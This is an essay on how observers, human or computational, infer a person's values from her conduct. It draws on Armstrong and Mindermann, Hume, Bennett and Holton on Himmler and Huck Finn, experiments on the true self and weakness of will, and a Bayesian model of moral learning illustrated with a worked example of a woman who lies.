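Suppose Nora sincerely believes that every lie is wrong. On Monday a violent man asks where her sister is hiding, and she lies to him. On Tuesday her boss asks about a deadline, and she lies to avoid embarrassment. Both times, she acts against her principle because of a feeling, and she feels guilty. Most people would say that Monday's lie shows that her principle is too simple and Tuesday's shows that she is weak-willed. They can tell the two apart because they have views about what matters more than honesty.

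### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem with Hume's point about "is" and "ought", treating a person's behavior as what is and her reward function as what ought to be. The two arguments do have the same structure. In both, getting from facts to a different kind of conclusion requires a premise that the facts don't supply.

However, the theorem is about what a person values, while Hume's problem is about what is right. Whether Nora values honesty doesn't determine whether lying is wrong. To get from her conduct to a conclusion about how she ought to behave, an observer would need one assumption to infer her values and another to show that they are good.

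Bennett's account of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, shows why identifying a person's values and deciding whether to follow them are separate problems. Bennett argues that Himmler had a morality, meaning principles he sincerely accepted and found hard to live up to. Knowing exactly what those principles were would not give anyone a reason to follow them.

A man like Himmler is easy to misread. Bennett thought that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims but overrode it, and that this caused his stomach pains. Holton points out that Himmler was already discussing the pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before the killings, and blaming them on his efforts to be good and decent. In the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler also said that decency was owed only to "those of our own blood". Holton finds no evidence that he ever felt normal sympathy for the people he meant to kill. Because this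 dispute is about what Himmler felt, letters and dates can help resolve it, though they could never resolve a dispute about whether genocide is wrong.

So how far the comparison holds depends on what "values" means. If Nora's values are whatever plays a certain role in her mind, the observer lacks evidence, and the missing assumption could be a fact about psychology. If her values are what she would care about after thinking well, he needs a standard for thinking well, and Hume's problem arises even in describing her. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function is closer to the second sense, because it is supposed to show which of her actions are mistakes, and calling an action a mistake implies that she should have done something else.

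### How people read each other

People often infer someone's values by consulting their own. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behavior they considered good than in behavior they considered bad. What they saw as the true self also depended on their own moral values. The tendency appeared whether the behavior came from the person's beliefs or feelings, so it isn't just a tendency to see feelings as closer to the true self than beliefs.

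Two observers who had seen everything Nora did could therefore disagree about her values. One who prizes honesty would say that she really values honesty and that her lies are lapses. Another, who thinks bluntness is cruel, would say that her kind lies reflect her real values and that she repeats the rule against lying only because someone taught it to her.

This way of judging is somewhat reasonable. Most people do care about honesty and kindness, so an observer who shares those values will often be right to assume that a stranger does too. This assumption is wrong about people whose values are unusual or terrible, and Bennett's belief that Himmler was suppressing his sympathy may be an example of this mistake. The observer also can't treat his conclusion as independent support for his own morals, because he used them to reach it.

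Readers' admiration for Huck may have a similar source. Holton quotes Arpaly and her coauthor Timothy Schroeder as saying that readers see Huck as a good boy with his heart in the right place. Nearly all modern readers think slavery is wrong, so they see his loyalty to Jim as reflecting the real Huck. A reader who accepted slavery might think his conscience did. Philosophers also disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues against James Montmarquet, who holds that Huck's action isn't praiseworthy because he doesn't believe that he should help Jim.

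Whether observers call someone weak-willed depends partly on their own morals. *Weakness of will, reasonability, and compulsion* (Beebe, 2013) summarizes earlier experiments in which people's judgments of weak will depended on whether the person had acted against her judgment or broken a resolution, and also on whether her action was morally good or bad. If people judge Nora in the same way, they may call her weak for lying to her boss but not for lying to protect her sister, although she went against her principle both times.

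Observers also have to decide what inner conflict shows about a person. In *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016), Starmans and Bloom asked children and adults to compare people who did the same thing with and without inner conflict. Adults thought better of someone who did the right thing after overcoming an immoral desire than of someone who never had the desire. Children aged three to eight did the reverse. When both people did something wrong, adults and older children preferred the one who had struggled, while children aged three to five preferred the one who hadn't.

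The adults' view seems sensible if a struggle shows that the person has a value that opposes the temptation. But it also shows that the person is tempted, and the younger children may have been responding to that. The experimenters also told people about the conflict, whereas Nora's observer has to infer it. If adults think better of liars who struggle, Nora has a reason to look troubled when someone catches her lying.

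### A model of moral learning

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory*, built a computational model of how a child could learn moral values from other people. In the model, a person's utility includes her own welfare and that of others, weighted by how much she cares about each person. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer these weights from what people do and say. It also infers general principles behind the weights, such as caring more about relatives or caring equally about everyone, so it can predict how a person will treat a stranger. It then adjusts its own values toward those of people it cares about and toward its own attachments and feelings.

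The model uses the Boltzmann rule to allow for lapses, so it treats them as random errors. Suppose each lie Nora tells to avoid embarrassment benefits her by 1 and harms the listener by 3, and she gives the listener's welfare a weight of w. Lying is then worth 1 − 3w to her. If she lies on 11 out of 20 occasions and β = 1, that value is about 0.2, so w is about 0.27. The learner would infer that Nora cares about a listener roughly a quarter as much as she cares about herself.

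Two of the other readings fit these lies equally well.

| Reading | Weight on the listener | Harm she thinks a lie does | Extra pull of embarrassment | Predicted lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares only a little | 0.27 | 3 | 0 | 55% |
| Weak will | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 55% |
| False belief | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 55% |

In the second and third rows, Nora cares about the listener as much as she does about herself. A learner that allows only for random error has to choose the first row. If it then adjusts its own values toward the ones it inferred, it adopts her weakness or ignorance as a principle and learns to care less about other people than she does.

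The learner could notice that something is wrong from how rarely Nora lies about money. If the stakes were the same, lying on only one occasion in 20 would imply a weight of about 1.3. Nora can't care about the same listeners both more and less than she cares about herself, so the learner has left something out. The discrepancy doesn't show what is missing, which could be embarrassment, a false belief about harm, or a greater risk of getting caught when she lies about money.

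Her condemnations of lying are evidence too, because the model learns from people's judgments as well as their actions. But if a single set of weights has to explain both, the model can only compromise between what she says and what she does. To represent weak will, it would need one set of weights for her judgments and something else, such as embarrassment, for her actions.

It would then have to decide which feelings belong with her values. The model adjusts its own values to fit its attachments, as Bennett thinks Huck should have done. Huck could have let his friendship with Jim change his mind about slavery, but he gave up on morality instead because he couldn't imagine any morality except the one he had learned. If Nora revised her principles to fit her dread of embarrassment, she would end up believing that lying to her boss is fine. To follow Huck's feeling for Jim but resist Nora's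 dread, a learner has to start with some view about which feelings should change a person's principles.
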